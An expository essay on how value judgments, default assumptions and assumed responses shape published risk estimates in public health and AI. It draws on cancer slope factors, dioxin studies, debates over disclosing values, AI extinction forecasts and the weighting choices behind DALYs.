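# Stating Values and Optimistic or Pessimistic Assumptions in Published Risk Estimates, in Public Health and AI

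## What a published risk estimate contains besides data

A risk estimate is a published statement, in numbers or words, of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. US regulators began calculating the cancer risk from low doses of chemicals in the mid-1970s, according to the National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994). Estimating the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer practice. Both kinds of estimate depend partly on data and partly on choices the data don't settle, such as which harms to count, how cautious to be where nobody has measured anything, and what to assume people will do about the danger. A reader who sees only the final number cannot tell how much of it came from the data.

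### The drinking-water example

Suppose a town's water contains 5 micrograms of a chemical per litre, and a health agency announces that the chemical will cause one extra cancer per 100,000 people. To calculate this, the agency takes an adult who weighs 60 kilograms and drinks two litres a day, which gives a daily dose of about 0.00017 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. It then derives a slope of 0.06 from an experiment on rats, which is the extra lifetime risk of cancer for each milligram per kilogram per day. Multiplying the dose by the slope gives 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

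All these figures are invented, but the method is common. UC Davis' *Dose-Response Assessment* defines the slope as a plausible upper-bound estimate of the probability of cancer over a 70-year lifetime of exposure. So the number is already a cautious estimate, although the agency's announcement doesn't indicate this.

The agency counted only cancers, so its figure would not include any kidney damage or harm to pregnancies that the chemical might also cause. It also had to decide which tumours to count, because rats in such experiments often develop benign tumours as well as malignant ones. Some benign tumours probably turn malignant and some probably do not, according to *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. If half of the extra tumours in the rats were benign, leaving them out would roughly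 halve the slope, and the agency would announce one extra cancer per 200,000 people from the same experiment.

Deciding whether to count the benign tumours is a value judgment, meaning a choice in an estimate that logic and evidence do not settle and that favours some interests or goals over others. Counting them favours the people who drink the water, while leaving them out favours whoever would pay to clean it. The philosopher of science Elliott (2019), in *Managing value‐laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment*, calls such choices value-laden because of their social consequences, whether or not the scientist had them in mind. By this definition, an agency that counted benign tumours out of habit still made a value judgment.

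Estimating the slope requires a bigger extrapolation. Experimenters give rats large doses because small ones would produce too few tumours to detect. The largest study on record in 1983 used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1 percent. The town's risk is a thousand times smaller. To estimate the risk from tap water using the laboratory results, the agency needs a dose-response model, a formula that links the dose to the probability of harm. Several formulas fit the same animal data about equally well but give different risk estimates at the low doses that regulators care about.

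The National Research Council's 1983 report gives a real example, the carcinogen dimethylnitrosamine. Three models applied to the same experiment estimated the dose that would cause cancer in one rat in a million at 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion. The highest dose is 90 times the lowest. (The report's next sentence gets the comparison backwards. A model that estimates a smaller dose for the same harm implies that the chemical is more dangerous.) If two models disagreed that much about the town's chemical, the concentration that goes with one cancer per 100,000 people would be 5 micrograms per litre under one model and 450 under the other.

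Agencies do not usually reopen this question for every chemical. They use a default assumption, which is a value or model applied by rule where evidence is missing and often chosen to err on the side of safety. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets one in its *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005), under which assessors draw a straight line down to low doses when they do not know enough about how a chemical causes cancer. The town's agency did the same when it multiplied dose by slope. Anyone who wants to replace a default with a different model has to provide the evidence for it, as the National Research Council pointed out in 1994.

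Before any of this, someone had to accept that the chemical causes cancer. Suppose one rat study found tumours and a second found none. The agency could act on the one positive study or wait for another. The town may buy a treatment plant that prevents nothing if the agency wrongly acts, while some people will fall ill who need not have if it wrongly waits. Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, and how much of it is acceptable depends on how bad each error would be. A town that could install a cheap filter might reasonably act on weaker evidence than a town that would have to abandon its only well, though philosophers dispute whether scientists should be the ones to weigh those consequences.

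The remaining choice is the assumed response, which is what an estimate supposes people, companies and governments will do to reduce the danger. It is easy to miss because it concerns the people rather than the chemical. The figure of one in 100,000 assumes no response, since it applies to someone who drinks the water for a whole lifetime. Assuming lifetime exposure is normal practice. The World Health Organization's *Guidelines for drinking-water quality* (2022) set most of their limits for a lifetime of consumption, and the Minnesota Department of Health's *Human Health-Based Water Guidance Table* uses an exposure period of zero to 70 years of age for cancer. But people who read that their water causes cancer may stop drinking it, and towns install filters.

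Suppose instead that the town removes the chemical after seven years. If risk depends only on the total dose, a child born at the start takes in a tenth of the lifetime amount, and the risk falls to one in a million. Both estimates are valid, but they are conditional. The first holds only if the town does nothing, and the second only if it acts in year seven. To forecast what will happen, an agency would have to estimate the probability that the town will remove the chemical in year seven. At even odds, the forecast is 0.55 extra cancers per 100,000 people (half of 1 plus half of 0.1). The word "will" in the agency's announcement makes a conditional estimate look like a forecast.

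### Risk assessment and risk management

The standard way to separate facts from policy in risk estimation dates from the 1983 report. Congress had asked for the study after disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances. One proposal was to move the scientific work out of the regulatory agencies, but the committee instead recommended that each agency maintain a clear conceptual distinction between risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessment means estimating how large a risk is, and risk management means deciding what to do about it. In making that decision, officials weigh cost, engineering, law and politics alongside the risk. The idea caught on quickly, and EPA (2015) dates the agency's endorsement to 1984.

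The committee divided assessment into four steps. In the town's case:

- Hazard identification settles whether the chemical can cause cancer.
- Dose-response assessment supplies the slope.
- Exposure assessment covers how much water people drink, and for how long.
- Risk characterization puts these together into one in 100,000, with the uncertainties attached.

Deciding whether a risk of one in 100,000 is tolerable is a matter of risk management, and further studies of rats would not settle it. The National Research Council reported in 1994 that, for hazardous air pollutants, EPA presumed a lifetime cancer risk of about one in 10,000 was acceptable for the most exposed person and aimed to bring the risk for as many people as possible down to one in a million. The town's risk falls between those two benchmarks.

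Risk assessment also involves value judgments, as the committee that separated it from risk management acknowledged. The committee listed 25 points in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment at which an assessor has to choose how to proceed, often among several scientifically plausible options. These options frequently differ in how cautious they are. For example, an assessor has to choose how to convert a rat's dose into a human one, and the method alone can change the calculated risk by a factor of up to 35. The committee called such decisions "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the wider social and economic decisions of risk management. Its successors in 1994 called them "science-policy choices".

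The line between risk assessment and risk management separates one set of value judgments from another, rather than facts from values. It is still useful because it gives people a reason to object when the price of a filter influences the choice of a dose-response model. The National Research Council worried about this kind of influence in 1983, because assessors could pick cautious options for the chemicals their agency wanted to regulate and lenient ones for the rest. It recommended that agencies write their rules for choosing in advance, and that each written assessment state the basis for the options chosen.

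Assumptions about responses also bring risk management into risk assessment. The 1983 definition allows assessors to estimate exposure either before or after regulatory controls. An estimate of exposure after controls includes a guess about what the managers will do and how well it will work. In the example, the assessor who assumes a filter in year seven is predicting a decision that her estimate is supposed to inform.

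### Three meanings of optimism

Critics of a risk estimate often call it optimistic or pessimistic, and they can mean quite different things.

"Optimistic" can describe a favourable value for an uncertain quantity, as when an assessor picks the dose-response model with the lower risk or assumes that children are no more sensitive than adults. It can also describe an expectation that people will respond well, for example that the town will find the money, the filter will work and residents will heed the warning. One estimate can combine caution about the chemical with optimism about the response, for instance if an agency uses the most cautious model available but assumes a prompt clean-up. Calling that whole estimate "conservative", the usual word for cautious in this field, would mislead anyone who wanted to know what happens if the town is slow to act.

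"Optimistic" can also describe a bias that the author does not notice. Imagine a toxicologist who has worked with a chemical for twenty years and never seen anyone harmed by it. She checks the positive rat study line by line, finds a flaw in its control group and sets it aside, but she reads the negative study only once. As far as she can tell, she has judged the quality of two experiments, not chosen a favourable assumption. In 1983 the National Research Council described how a scientist's weighing of studies mixes fact, experience and personal values in a way that is hard to untangle, so that she may see as scientific judgment what a regulator sees as a decision about how cautious to be. Elliott, in *Managing Values in Science and Risk Assessment*, says one obstacle to openness is that scientists frequently do not recognize that they are making value judgments.

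An author can disclose a favourable value or an expected response because she knows that she chose it, but she cannot disclose a bias that she has not noticed. Her sincere statement that she has none is weak evidence, so somebody has to check. A second team can work from the same studies without seeing the first team's answer. A reviewer can list the choices that the evidence left open and see whether nearly all of them lean the same way, which is suspicious, though it may only reflect a deliberate policy of caution. Where outcomes are available, anyone can compare an author's earlier estimates with what happened. Elliott also recommends collaboration across disciplines, because outsiders can spot assumptions that insiders share. These checks work equally well for unnoticed pessimism, which is just as possible in someone who has spent a career on the chemical's victims.

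### Who publishes estimates of AI risk

An estimate for drinking water usually comes from a public agency that follows written guidelines. Estimates of AI risk come from more varied sources. Individual authors publish them in papers and essays, sometimes by breaking a path to catastrophe into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities. Expert panels publish pooled forecasts, typically the median answer to a survey question. AI companies publish risk reports, which assess their own systems and safeguards for catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators, both government institutes and private organisations, test the companies' systems, and some also assess a company's risk report, which is called an external review.

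The choices in the water example appear in all of these, but in different places. An individual author can state each assumption beside the step it affects. A panel's median is harder to interpret because one member may have assumed that governments will step in before a disaster and another that they will not, so the median is not an estimate under either assumption. The estimate in a company's risk report depends heavily on whether the company's own safeguards will hold, so the assumed response is partly the company's prediction about itself. An evaluator's test may show what a system can do when skilled people test its limits. By itself, this is closer to hazard identification than to a full risk estimate because it leaves out how often anyone will try.

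The evidence also differs. In public health, researchers can often count past cases and compare how many people fell ill with and without exposure. The contrast is limited, though, because WHO has few of the human studies it prefers for setting drinking-water limits and relies on laboratory animals for most chemicals. The town's figure of one in 100,000 was extrapolated far below anything measured, but it was still based on counted tumours.

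Some AI harms, such as fraud, leave cases to count in the same way. A catastrophe that has not happened leaves none, so authors work from capability tests, smaller incidents, comparisons with other technologies, and argument. Waiting for more evidence also helps less with AI, because developers replace systems within months or a few years, often before anyone could check an estimate against the record, while a chemical stays the same for the seventy years of a lifetime estimate. A reader who doubts a figure for AI catastrophe may have little to examine except the assumptions, if the author has stated them, whereas one who doubts the town's slope can re-examine the rat data or pay for a new experiment.

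## Deciding whether to disclose values and assumptions

For a long time, most philosophers of science held that social and ethical values should not influence how scientists collect data, analyse them and draw conclusions. Under this value-free ideal, values may still influence which questions scientists study and what governments do with the answers. An assessor who met the ideal would have technical assumptions to disclose but no value judgments, so the case for disclosing value judgments starts with an argument against the ideal.

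### The argument from inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner set out the argument in 1953. He thought the usual complaints about the ideal, such as that scientists are only human or that values decide which topics they study, were too weak. A defender could accept both and still insist that a perfect scientist would make no value judgments in the science itself. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, explains that Rudner aimed his argument at this perfect scientist.

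Rudner started from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so the scientist has to decide when it is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question when a mistake could make people ill.

The town with the suspect chemical could act on weaker evidence if its remedy is cheap. Suppose that treating the water costs $2 million whether or not the chemical causes cancer, and that leaving it untreated costs the equivalent of $20 million in illness if it does. If p is the probability that the chemical causes cancer, doing nothing has an expected cost of 20p million dollars, so treatment is cheaper once p exceeds 2/20, or 10 percent. If the only remedy were to abandon the well for $10 million, the threshold would rise to 50 percent. The $20 million figure is a judgment about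 how much avoiding illness is worth, so toxicologists can't derive it from the rat data.

The argument doesn't justify believing something because one would like it to be true. The philosopher Carl Hempel, who coined the term "inductive risk", insisted that a value judgment can neither support a hypothesis nor count against it. The $20 million changes how much evidence the agency should demand, but it is not evidence about the chemical.

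Scientists do disagree in this way. In June 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Congress that global warming was already happening, when many of his colleagues were reluctant to say so. Elliott uses the dispute as an example of inductive risk. Hansen and one of his critics, Danny Harvey, were thinking about the consequences of different mistakes. Hansen thought the possible effects of warming were so serious that it was time to "stop waffling", while Harvey worried that ten years without further warming might derail policy.

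It is less clear whether Rudner's argument works against a perfect scientist. Dressel models an ideal scientist who chooses a threshold of evidence by weighing scientific benefits against social ones, and finds that the scientist could give the social ones no weight. On this account, scientists can in principle avoid value judgments, although Dressel also concludes that they sometimes ought to make them. A scientist who ignores the social consequences has still made a choice that readers might want to know about.

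### Choices made before the conclusion

Rudner wrote about the moment when a scientist accepts a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, the philosopher Douglas (2000) argued that scientists run the same kind of risk much earlier, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Her example was research on dioxins, a class of toxic pollutants, particularly a 1978 rat study by Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Regulators relied heavily on that study when they set limits for dioxins.

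Experimenters must choose a standard of statistical significance, which is how large the difference between dosed and undosed animals must be before they attribute it to the chemical. With a fixed number of rats, a stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. More rats would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of only 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s. Experimenters usually test doses a factor of ten apart, so if they miss a real effect at one dose, the "safe" dose they report can be at least ten times too high.

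The pathologists who examined the rats' livers had to decide which abnormalities were tumours. Different pathologists read the same slides from the female rats in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and the tumour counts differed each time. Seven pathologists, assembled at the paper industry's request, did the 1990 reading. They could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they voted, and their article described four votes out of seven as a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation as a result of the 1990 reading. A pathologist who classifies more borderline cases as harmless will raise fewer false alarms but miss more cancers. Hiding the rats' doses from the pathologists would not have fully solved the problem, because liver damage visible on the slides revealed the two higher doses, where most of the borderline cases were.

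At the lowest dose, 1 nanogram per kilogram of body weight per day, the rats had no significant excess of tumours. That could mean that dioxin is harmless below some threshold, or that the study was too small. A group of 50 rats cannot reveal a one percent increase in cancer, which would matter a great deal in a population of millions. The other evidence was also mixed. At the middle dose, eight of the nine cancerous livers also showed acute toxic damage. If the damage caused the cancers, a threshold is plausible, because toxic damage of this kind generally has one. But dioxin also promotes tumours in other organs. Countries that assumed a threshold set their limits about 100 times higher than those that did not, such as the US.

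The philosopher Ernan McMullin argued that scientists could leave the consequences of error to whoever used their results. Douglas replied that users never find out about most of these choices. An official who receives an estimate for dioxin can't know that a different reading of the borderline slides would have changed it, so if the scientists don't consider the consequences, nobody will. She added that scientists need not consider social consequences when they are nearly certain, or when an error would affect nobody outside the field, as in research on beams of atoms.

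### From value judgments to disclosure

Douglas concluded that scientists should weigh the consequences of error. The argument that they should also publish how they weighed them needs the further premise that readers may weigh the errors differently and have a right to do so. A conscientious pathologist could act on Douglas's conclusion by thinking hard about her borderline cases and still report only the count.

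Elliott supplies that premise in his recommendations to food-safety regulators. He wants scientists to be as clear as they can about their data, methods, models and assumptions, so that others can see how the results might have differed. Disclosure should also make disagreements less bitter. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the International Agency for Research on Cancer reached different conclusions about the weedkiller glyphosate, and observers could easily have attributed this to corruption or ideology. EFSA's director pointed out that the two agencies had considered different evidence and used different methods. Once people know that, they can argue about which method to prefer.

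Elliott admits that disclosure has limits. No assessor could list every value judgment in a study, and a reader who learns of a disputed choice may be unable to do anything about it. If she disagrees with the analysis, she can redo it when the data are public, but if she thinks the researchers collected the wrong data, she needs a new study. Companies that fund regulatory research often have strong reasons not to release the data. For these reasons, Elliott treats transparency as one of three principles, along with the principles that value judgments should reflect broad social and ethical priorities and that scientists should discuss them with the people they affect. He also asks regulators to examine how international bodies write the guidelines for risk studies, because the guidelines settle many value judgments in advance and civil society groups can find it hard to take part in writing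 them.

Sander Greenland has made a similar case in epidemiology. He argues that values influence every risk assessment because they influence the choice of method, and that calls for objectivity are too vague to help. He would instead ask for qualities that readers can check, such as whether a report discloses the key information they want and whether its method starts out neutral between the competing hypotheses. But when he compared two authors who both appeared to value openness and neutrality and wrote about ostensibly the same issues, he found that they had very different ideas of what those words required. Readers therefore learn little from a promise of transparency until somebody specifies what authors have to disclose.

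### Reporting probabilities instead

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the oldest reply to Rudner in 1956. He argued that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do. The town's toxicologist would report that the chemical has a 15 percent chance of causing cancer, and the council would compare this with its own threshold, whether that was 10 or 50 percent.

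MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends a modern version of this position for risk assessment. He agrees that values belong in decisions about which risks to study and what to do about them, but he objects to putting them into the estimate, where assessors would apply them informally and readers would not see them. He argues that assessors mostly measure risks rather than accept or reject hypotheses, and that they should aim only to describe the world accurately. He would put values into a separate, formal decision analysis that compares the available actions and states how much each outcome matters.

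Douglas's dioxin study looks like a problem for this position because a pathologist must either count a tumour or not. MacGillivray answers that assessors can run more than one model, vary the uncertain inputs and pass all the results to the decision-makers. With dioxin, three readings of the slides and two dose-response models would give six estimates, and the assessor could publish all six. He adds that written guidelines already determine many of these choices, so individual assessors have less freedom than the philosophers suppose, though he grants that this moves the value judgments to the institutions that write the guidelines.

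Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply that somebody still has to decide which models to run, how many are enough and which studies count as evidence. Publishing six estimates for dioxin would not help a reader who objected to starting from the Dow study. Even a probability is a claim that could be wrong. An assessor can state it precisely and risk error, or give a wide range and risk being useless, and no formula determines how to balance these risks. MacGillivray accepts that assessors can rarely characterize every source of uncertainty formally.

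Hicks and colleagues have the better argument on this point, but for someone writing an estimate, the two sides differ less than they seem to. MacGillivray's method is itself a form of disclosure, because it requires assessors to publish their alternative assumptions and officials to publish their values. It works best when few choices are contested and assessors can recalculate the result under each alternative. Assessors can only describe other choices, such as which studies they selected.

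### Probabilities of extinction from AI

Jeffrey's proposal also assumes that the probability has some basis. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor deny this for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that before a government restricts people's freedom, it needs a justification it can explain to the public, and that a forecaster has only three ways to provide one.

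The usual way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as car insurers do with accidents, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened. Another way is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. That leaves personal judgment, and experts disagree widely. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 percent or less. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

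A forecaster's good record on other questions would not show whether to believe their risk estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet their forecasts would differ on only about one question in a hundred, and their scores would differ very little. Under a common scoring rule, telling them apart reliably would take around a hundred million forecasts.

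If all this is right, an author does not justify her number by stating her premises. Narayanan and Kapoor still want forecasters to state their premises and explain their process and evidence, so that policymakers can judge whether the justification is good enough. They praise the 2022 tournament for doing this, and they think policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect researchers' numbers and report the average.

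Stating premises can also let readers check part of an estimate when they can't check all of it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an author reaches 3 percent by multiplying a 60 percent chance that some company builds a system of a certain ability by 2040 by a 5 percent chance that the system then escapes control and kills everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can forecast well-defined technical milestones and build a track record of doing so, so a reader has some means of checking the 60 percent, but no such means of checking the 5 percent. A reader who sees only the final 3 percent can't tell that nearly all of the doubt is about the second factor.

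Narayanan and Kapoor disclose an assumption of their own in a footnote. They examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not why they might underestimate it, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictive policies. They defend this with a principle of liberal democracy, but it has the same effect as a high threshold in Rudner's argument, since it treats a needless restriction as the error to guard against.

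A reader commented beneath the essay to ask how, if nobody can estimate the risk, the authors can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably make extinction more likely. The essay recommends policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader wanted them to also help if the risk were high. This is a fair objection to the authors' confidence about restrictions, which they leave for a later essay to defend, but it gives no reason to believe 3 percent rather than 0.38 percent.

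How much that difference matters depends on the policymaker's threshold for acting. A policymaker who thinks that ignoring a real danger would be 100 times as bad as taking precautions should act when the risk is above 1 percent, and so would act on the AI experts' median but not on the other forecasters' median. One who wants to be at least 50 percent sure would act on neither, so the policymaker with the lower threshold has more need to know where the estimates came from.

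### Whose values should count

MacGillivray also objects that scientists are not elected. Toxicologists have no special expertise in ethics and are not typical of the population, and if their values affect an estimate, those values affect everyone who relies on it. Disclosure would help people notice this but would not give the scientists any more authority.

The philosopher Andrew Schroeder answers that scientists need not use their own values. According to Hicks and colleagues, he proposes that scientists instead use values that the public's representatives have endorsed, such as an environmental agency's legal duty to protect human health. An assessor at such an agency could classify borderline tumours as malignant because the law requires her to put health first, whatever she thinks of the law. Schroeder also doubts that announcing personal values is practical, and expects that scientists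 who did so would lose the trust of people who don't share those values.

Anyone who can follow this proposal probably should, because it gives an author a better reason for her choices than personal preference, and one that is easier to state in public. But she still needs to disclose how she interpreted her mandate. A duty to protect health does not specify how many false alarms are acceptable, so she has to decide, and readers can object to her decision only if they know what it was. Public consultation has not yet settled this because, as MacGillivray observes, it has mostly dealt with which questions to ask and which consequences matter, not with how much evidence is enough. Independent authors and AI companies also have no legal mandate of this kind, so a company that claimed to apply society's values to its own products would need to state its source for those values.

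### Openness and deserved trust

Stephen John, another philosopher, thinks openness can do harm even when scientists have behaved well. Many people believe good science is free of values. When they learn how scientists actually work, they may conclude that something has gone wrong and stop trusting researchers who deserve their trust.

The vote on the rat livers shows how this could happen. Pathologists know that borderline slides are hard to classify and that a panel of seven is probably more reliable than one person. But somebody who thinks a tumour is either there or not may hear that the experts voted and decide that the result was political. Learning about the vote would then make her worse at judging how far to trust the study.

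The argument shows that disclosure alone will not produce trust in the people who deserve it, but it doesn't show that silence would do better. Silence works only while nobody finds out, and risk estimates that affect industries attract lawyers, rival experts and journalists who look for undisclosed value judgments. A reader who discovers a concealed value judgment has a good reason to be suspicious, not just a mistaken picture of science. Silence would also protect authors who don't deserve trust, since readers could not tell a careful panel from a biased one. John's warning is a good reason to explain why the pathologists had to vote, not just report that they did.

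### Experiments on disclosed values

In *Values in environmental research*, Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) tested how much trust an author loses by disclosing values. In September 2015 they showed 494 American adults, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, the last slide of a talk on bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastics whose health effects scientists dispute. The speaker, an invented scientist named Dr Riley Spence, concluded either that BPA harms people or that it does not. Some versions of the slide also stated a value, either economic growth or public health. Participants then rated Spence from 1 to 7 on qualities such as competence and honesty.

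Stating a preference for economic growth lowered Spence's average rating by 0.75 points compared with stating no value, and stating a preference for public health lowered it by 0.31. Spence's conclusion had a larger effect. The average rating was 1.05 points higher when Spence found BPA harmful than when Spence found it harmless.

The penalty also seemed to depend on whether the conclusion suited the stated value. Among participants who put public health first, Spence lost 0.63 points after stating the same priority and finding BPA harmful, but almost nothing after stating it and finding BPA harmless. Participants who put growth first showed a similar pattern when Spence favoured growth. People apparently gave credit for a conclusion that went against the scientist's known preferences. The groups were small, with only about 30 people per condition among those who put growth first, and the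 sample was younger, more male, more educated and more liberal than the US public. Elliott and colleagues called their results exploratory and asked for a replication.

The press was less cautious. Nautilus' *Should Scientists Publish Their Personal Biases* (2017) asked whether scientists would gain trust by being open about their values, and answered, "Nope. Transparency hurts."

The replication, which Hicks and the cognitive psychologist Lobato published in 2022, found that stating a value had a smaller effect. Hicks (2023) discusses it in *The Nature endorsement and the value-free ideal*. Hicks and Lobato showed the same slides to 988 American adults in October 2021 and measured trustworthiness on an established 14-item scale, also scored from 1 to 7. Stating a value lowered the rating by 0.12 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 0.28 to a gain of 0.04, so the true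 effect may be zero. The same analysis of the 2015 data gave a loss of 0.52 points. The effect of the conclusion was about one point in both studies.

In the replication, Spence scored about 0.65 points higher when stating a preference for public health rather than economic growth. Combined with the averages, this implies that stating growth lowered the score by about 0.4 points and stating public health raised it by about 0.2. After accounting for which value Spence stated, Hicks and Lobato found no clear benefit from Spence having the same values as the participant (the estimate was 0.11 points, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.37).

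The replication is larger and deserves more weight, but it also has problems. About 57 percent of the participants had a university degree, compared with 38 percent of American adults, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by more than two to one. The researchers forgot to ask participants about their own values, and only 85 percent answered when asked later. The scale measures how trustworthy Spence seemed, not whether participants believed what Spence said about BPA.

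Neither experiment tested the kind of disclosure that a risk estimate needs. Spence's slide declared a national priority and then gave a conclusion, without explaining how one had affected the other. An assessor who writes that she counted borderline tumours as malignant, and that leaving them out would halve the risk, tells her readers something quite different. They might trust her more for it, or less. (Researchers have also run experiments on stating uncertainty, but an author can give a range without saying anything about her values.)

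Newer work is more encouraging but even less directly about risk estimates. *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors* (2025), in *Science Communication*, reports that trust increased when American adults read a medical scientist's first-person account of the values behind developing an AI technology. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Sharing stories about personal values builds trust and interest in science* draws a similar lesson for health communicators, on the grounds that people look for care, integrity and shared values as well as competence. But it is harder for a scientist to admit that a value judgment changed a result than to explain why she went into medicine, which gives people a reason to like her. An appealing story about her motives could even distract readers from the judgment.

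### When disclosure is worth its cost

Disclosure takes up the author's time and the reader's attention, and it may reduce trust somewhat. Nobody can disclose everything, so the best test for including a choice is whether a different one would change what somebody does. The assumption of a threshold for dioxin passes easily, because it changed national limits by a factor of about 100. A rounding convention that changes an estimate by 2 percent usually fails, unless the estimate is very close to a legal limit. An author who doesn't know how much a choice matters should find out before deciding to leave it out.

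Disclosure is more valuable when readers can use it. If the author can recalculate the estimate under the alternative assumption, publishing both results is far more useful than warning that values influenced the estimate. If she can't, she can at least say whether her choice raised or lowered it. Publishing the evidence as well, as Ajeya Cotra has proposed for AI, would let readers try assumptions the author never considered. If the author followed a public guideline in making the choice, citing it takes little effort and is normally enough, unless the audience is arguing about the guideline itself.

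The loss of trust seems small on average, and the replication suggests that it falls mainly on authors who declare an economic priority. Those authors may be tempted not to disclose it, but their readers have the most reason to want to know. A company that estimates the risk from its own product is in a similar position even if it declares no values, because readers know it wants to sell the product. They will guess at its priorities anyway, and a specific account of the choices it made would at least give them better information.

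Whether to disclose also depends on the document. A notice telling residents to boil their water should say what to do and why, and a paragraph about borderline tumours would get in the way. That paragraph can go in the assessment behind the notice, where officials, companies and residents who want to challenge the decision will look for it.

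## Stating which harms are counted and how they are weighed

The agency in the drinking-water example counted cancers and left out kidney damage. To include both, it would need a common unit, because adding one fatal cancer to thirty cases of kidney disease doesn't give a meaningful total. Public health has had such a unit since the early 1990s, when Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez began the Global Burden of Disease study for the World Bank. The study estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury in every region of the world. Its authors had to decide how bad each illness is and what a year of life is worth at different ages, and they published those decisions.

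### The disability-adjusted life year

The study's unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one lost year of healthy life. An early death adds one DALY for each year the person had left, according to a standard life expectancy. An illness adds the number of years it lasts multiplied by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a condition as bad as death. The burden of a disease is the total DALYs from death and illness among everyone affected.

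Suppose that for every 100,000 people in the town, the chemical causes one fatal cancer, which takes 20 years of life, and 30 cases of kidney disease that last 20 years each. The cancer accounts for 20 DALYs. If kidney disease has a disability weight of 0.1, it accounts for 60 DALYs, and the agency's cancer figure leaves out three-quarters of the harm. If the weight is 0.03, kidney disease accounts for only 18, slightly less than the cancer. A kidney specialist can describe what the illness does to people, but she can't measure which weight is right, because the weight is a judgment about how bad it is to live that way.

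The weights depend a good deal on whom researchers ask and what they ask. In the 1990s, panels of health professionals set the weights by judging trade-offs, such as how many cures for blindness would be worth as much as extending the lives of 1,000 healthy people. They gave blindness a weight of about 0.6. For the 2010 edition, researchers asked more than 30,000 members of the public which of two imaginary people was healthier, and the weight for blindness fell to 0.195. Forty years of blindness therefore counted as 7.8 DALYs instead of about 24, although living with blindness had not become easier. The wording of the question may be part of the reason, since a blind person with no other illness can seem fairly healthy even to somebody who would give up a great deal to avoid going blind.

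### Age weighting and discounting

The early editions also weighted years of life by age, counting a year lived at age x as 0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x) years. The weight is almost zero in a newborn's first weeks, peaks at 1.5 at age 25 and falls to 0.7 by age 70. Murray defended age weighting by arguing that young adults look after children and old people, so others suffer when a young adult falls ill. The economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson objected that a measure of ill health should count a year the same whoever loses it.

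Discounting makes future years count for less than present ones. At a rate of 3 percent a year, a year of life that lies t years ahead counts as e^(−0.03t) years, which is about half when t is 23. A loss of the next L years, starting now, counts as (1 − e^(−rL))/r years, where r is the discount rate. If one person loses 80 years of life and another loses 40, the first loss is twice as large without discounting. At 3 percent, the losses become 30.3 and 23.3 years, and the ratio falls to 1.3 to 1.

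A difference of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose one programme would save ten people with 80 years left each, and another would save fifteen people with 40 years left each. The first saves more years of life without discounting (800 against 600), but the second saves more with discounting (349 against 303).

A reasonable argument for discounting future health benefits is that, without it, a health ministry would always have a reason to delay treatment. If money earns interest and a life saved later counts as much as one saved today, the ministry could do more good by investing its budget and treating more people in the future. The same would be true the following year, so it would never treat anyone.

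Murray listed these choices in a 1994 paper and gave the full formula, including a symbol for the discount rate. He and Lopez added a symbol for turning age weighting on or off in their 1996 volume on the study, and recalculated the results under other settings. Later tables often put the settings in the label, so that DALYs(3,1) means 3 percent discounting with age weights and DALYs(0,0) means neither. Anyone who disagreed with the discount rate could see it in the label, look up the formula and work out what a different rate would do.

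### What the 2010 edition changed

The Global Burden of Disease Study 2010 dropped discounting and age weighting after consultation with philosophers, ethicists and economists. It used the DALY to measure only how much health people lose, and treated how much society should care about the timing of the loss or the person's age as a separate question. MacGillivray likewise asks assessors to leave values to a later decision analysis. A ministry can still discount when it compares programmes, but it now has to do so itself and openly.

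Under the original settings, the death of a newborn girl and the death of a 25-year-old woman each counted as about 33 DALYs. In the 2010 edition, they counted as 86 and 61, with a small part of the increase coming from a longer standard life expectancy. These changes gave diseases that kill infants a much larger share of the world's measured burden for the same number of deaths.

Critics point out that value judgments remain. Counting every year equally still means choosing a discount rate of zero. The authors also measure every early death against a standard life expectancy of 86 years at birth, wherever the person lived. Most people would probably find that fair, but it isn't an estimate of how long a baby in a poor country would otherwise have lived. The totals leave out stillbirths and the strain on people who care for the sick, and a DALY counts the same whether the person affected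 is rich or poor.

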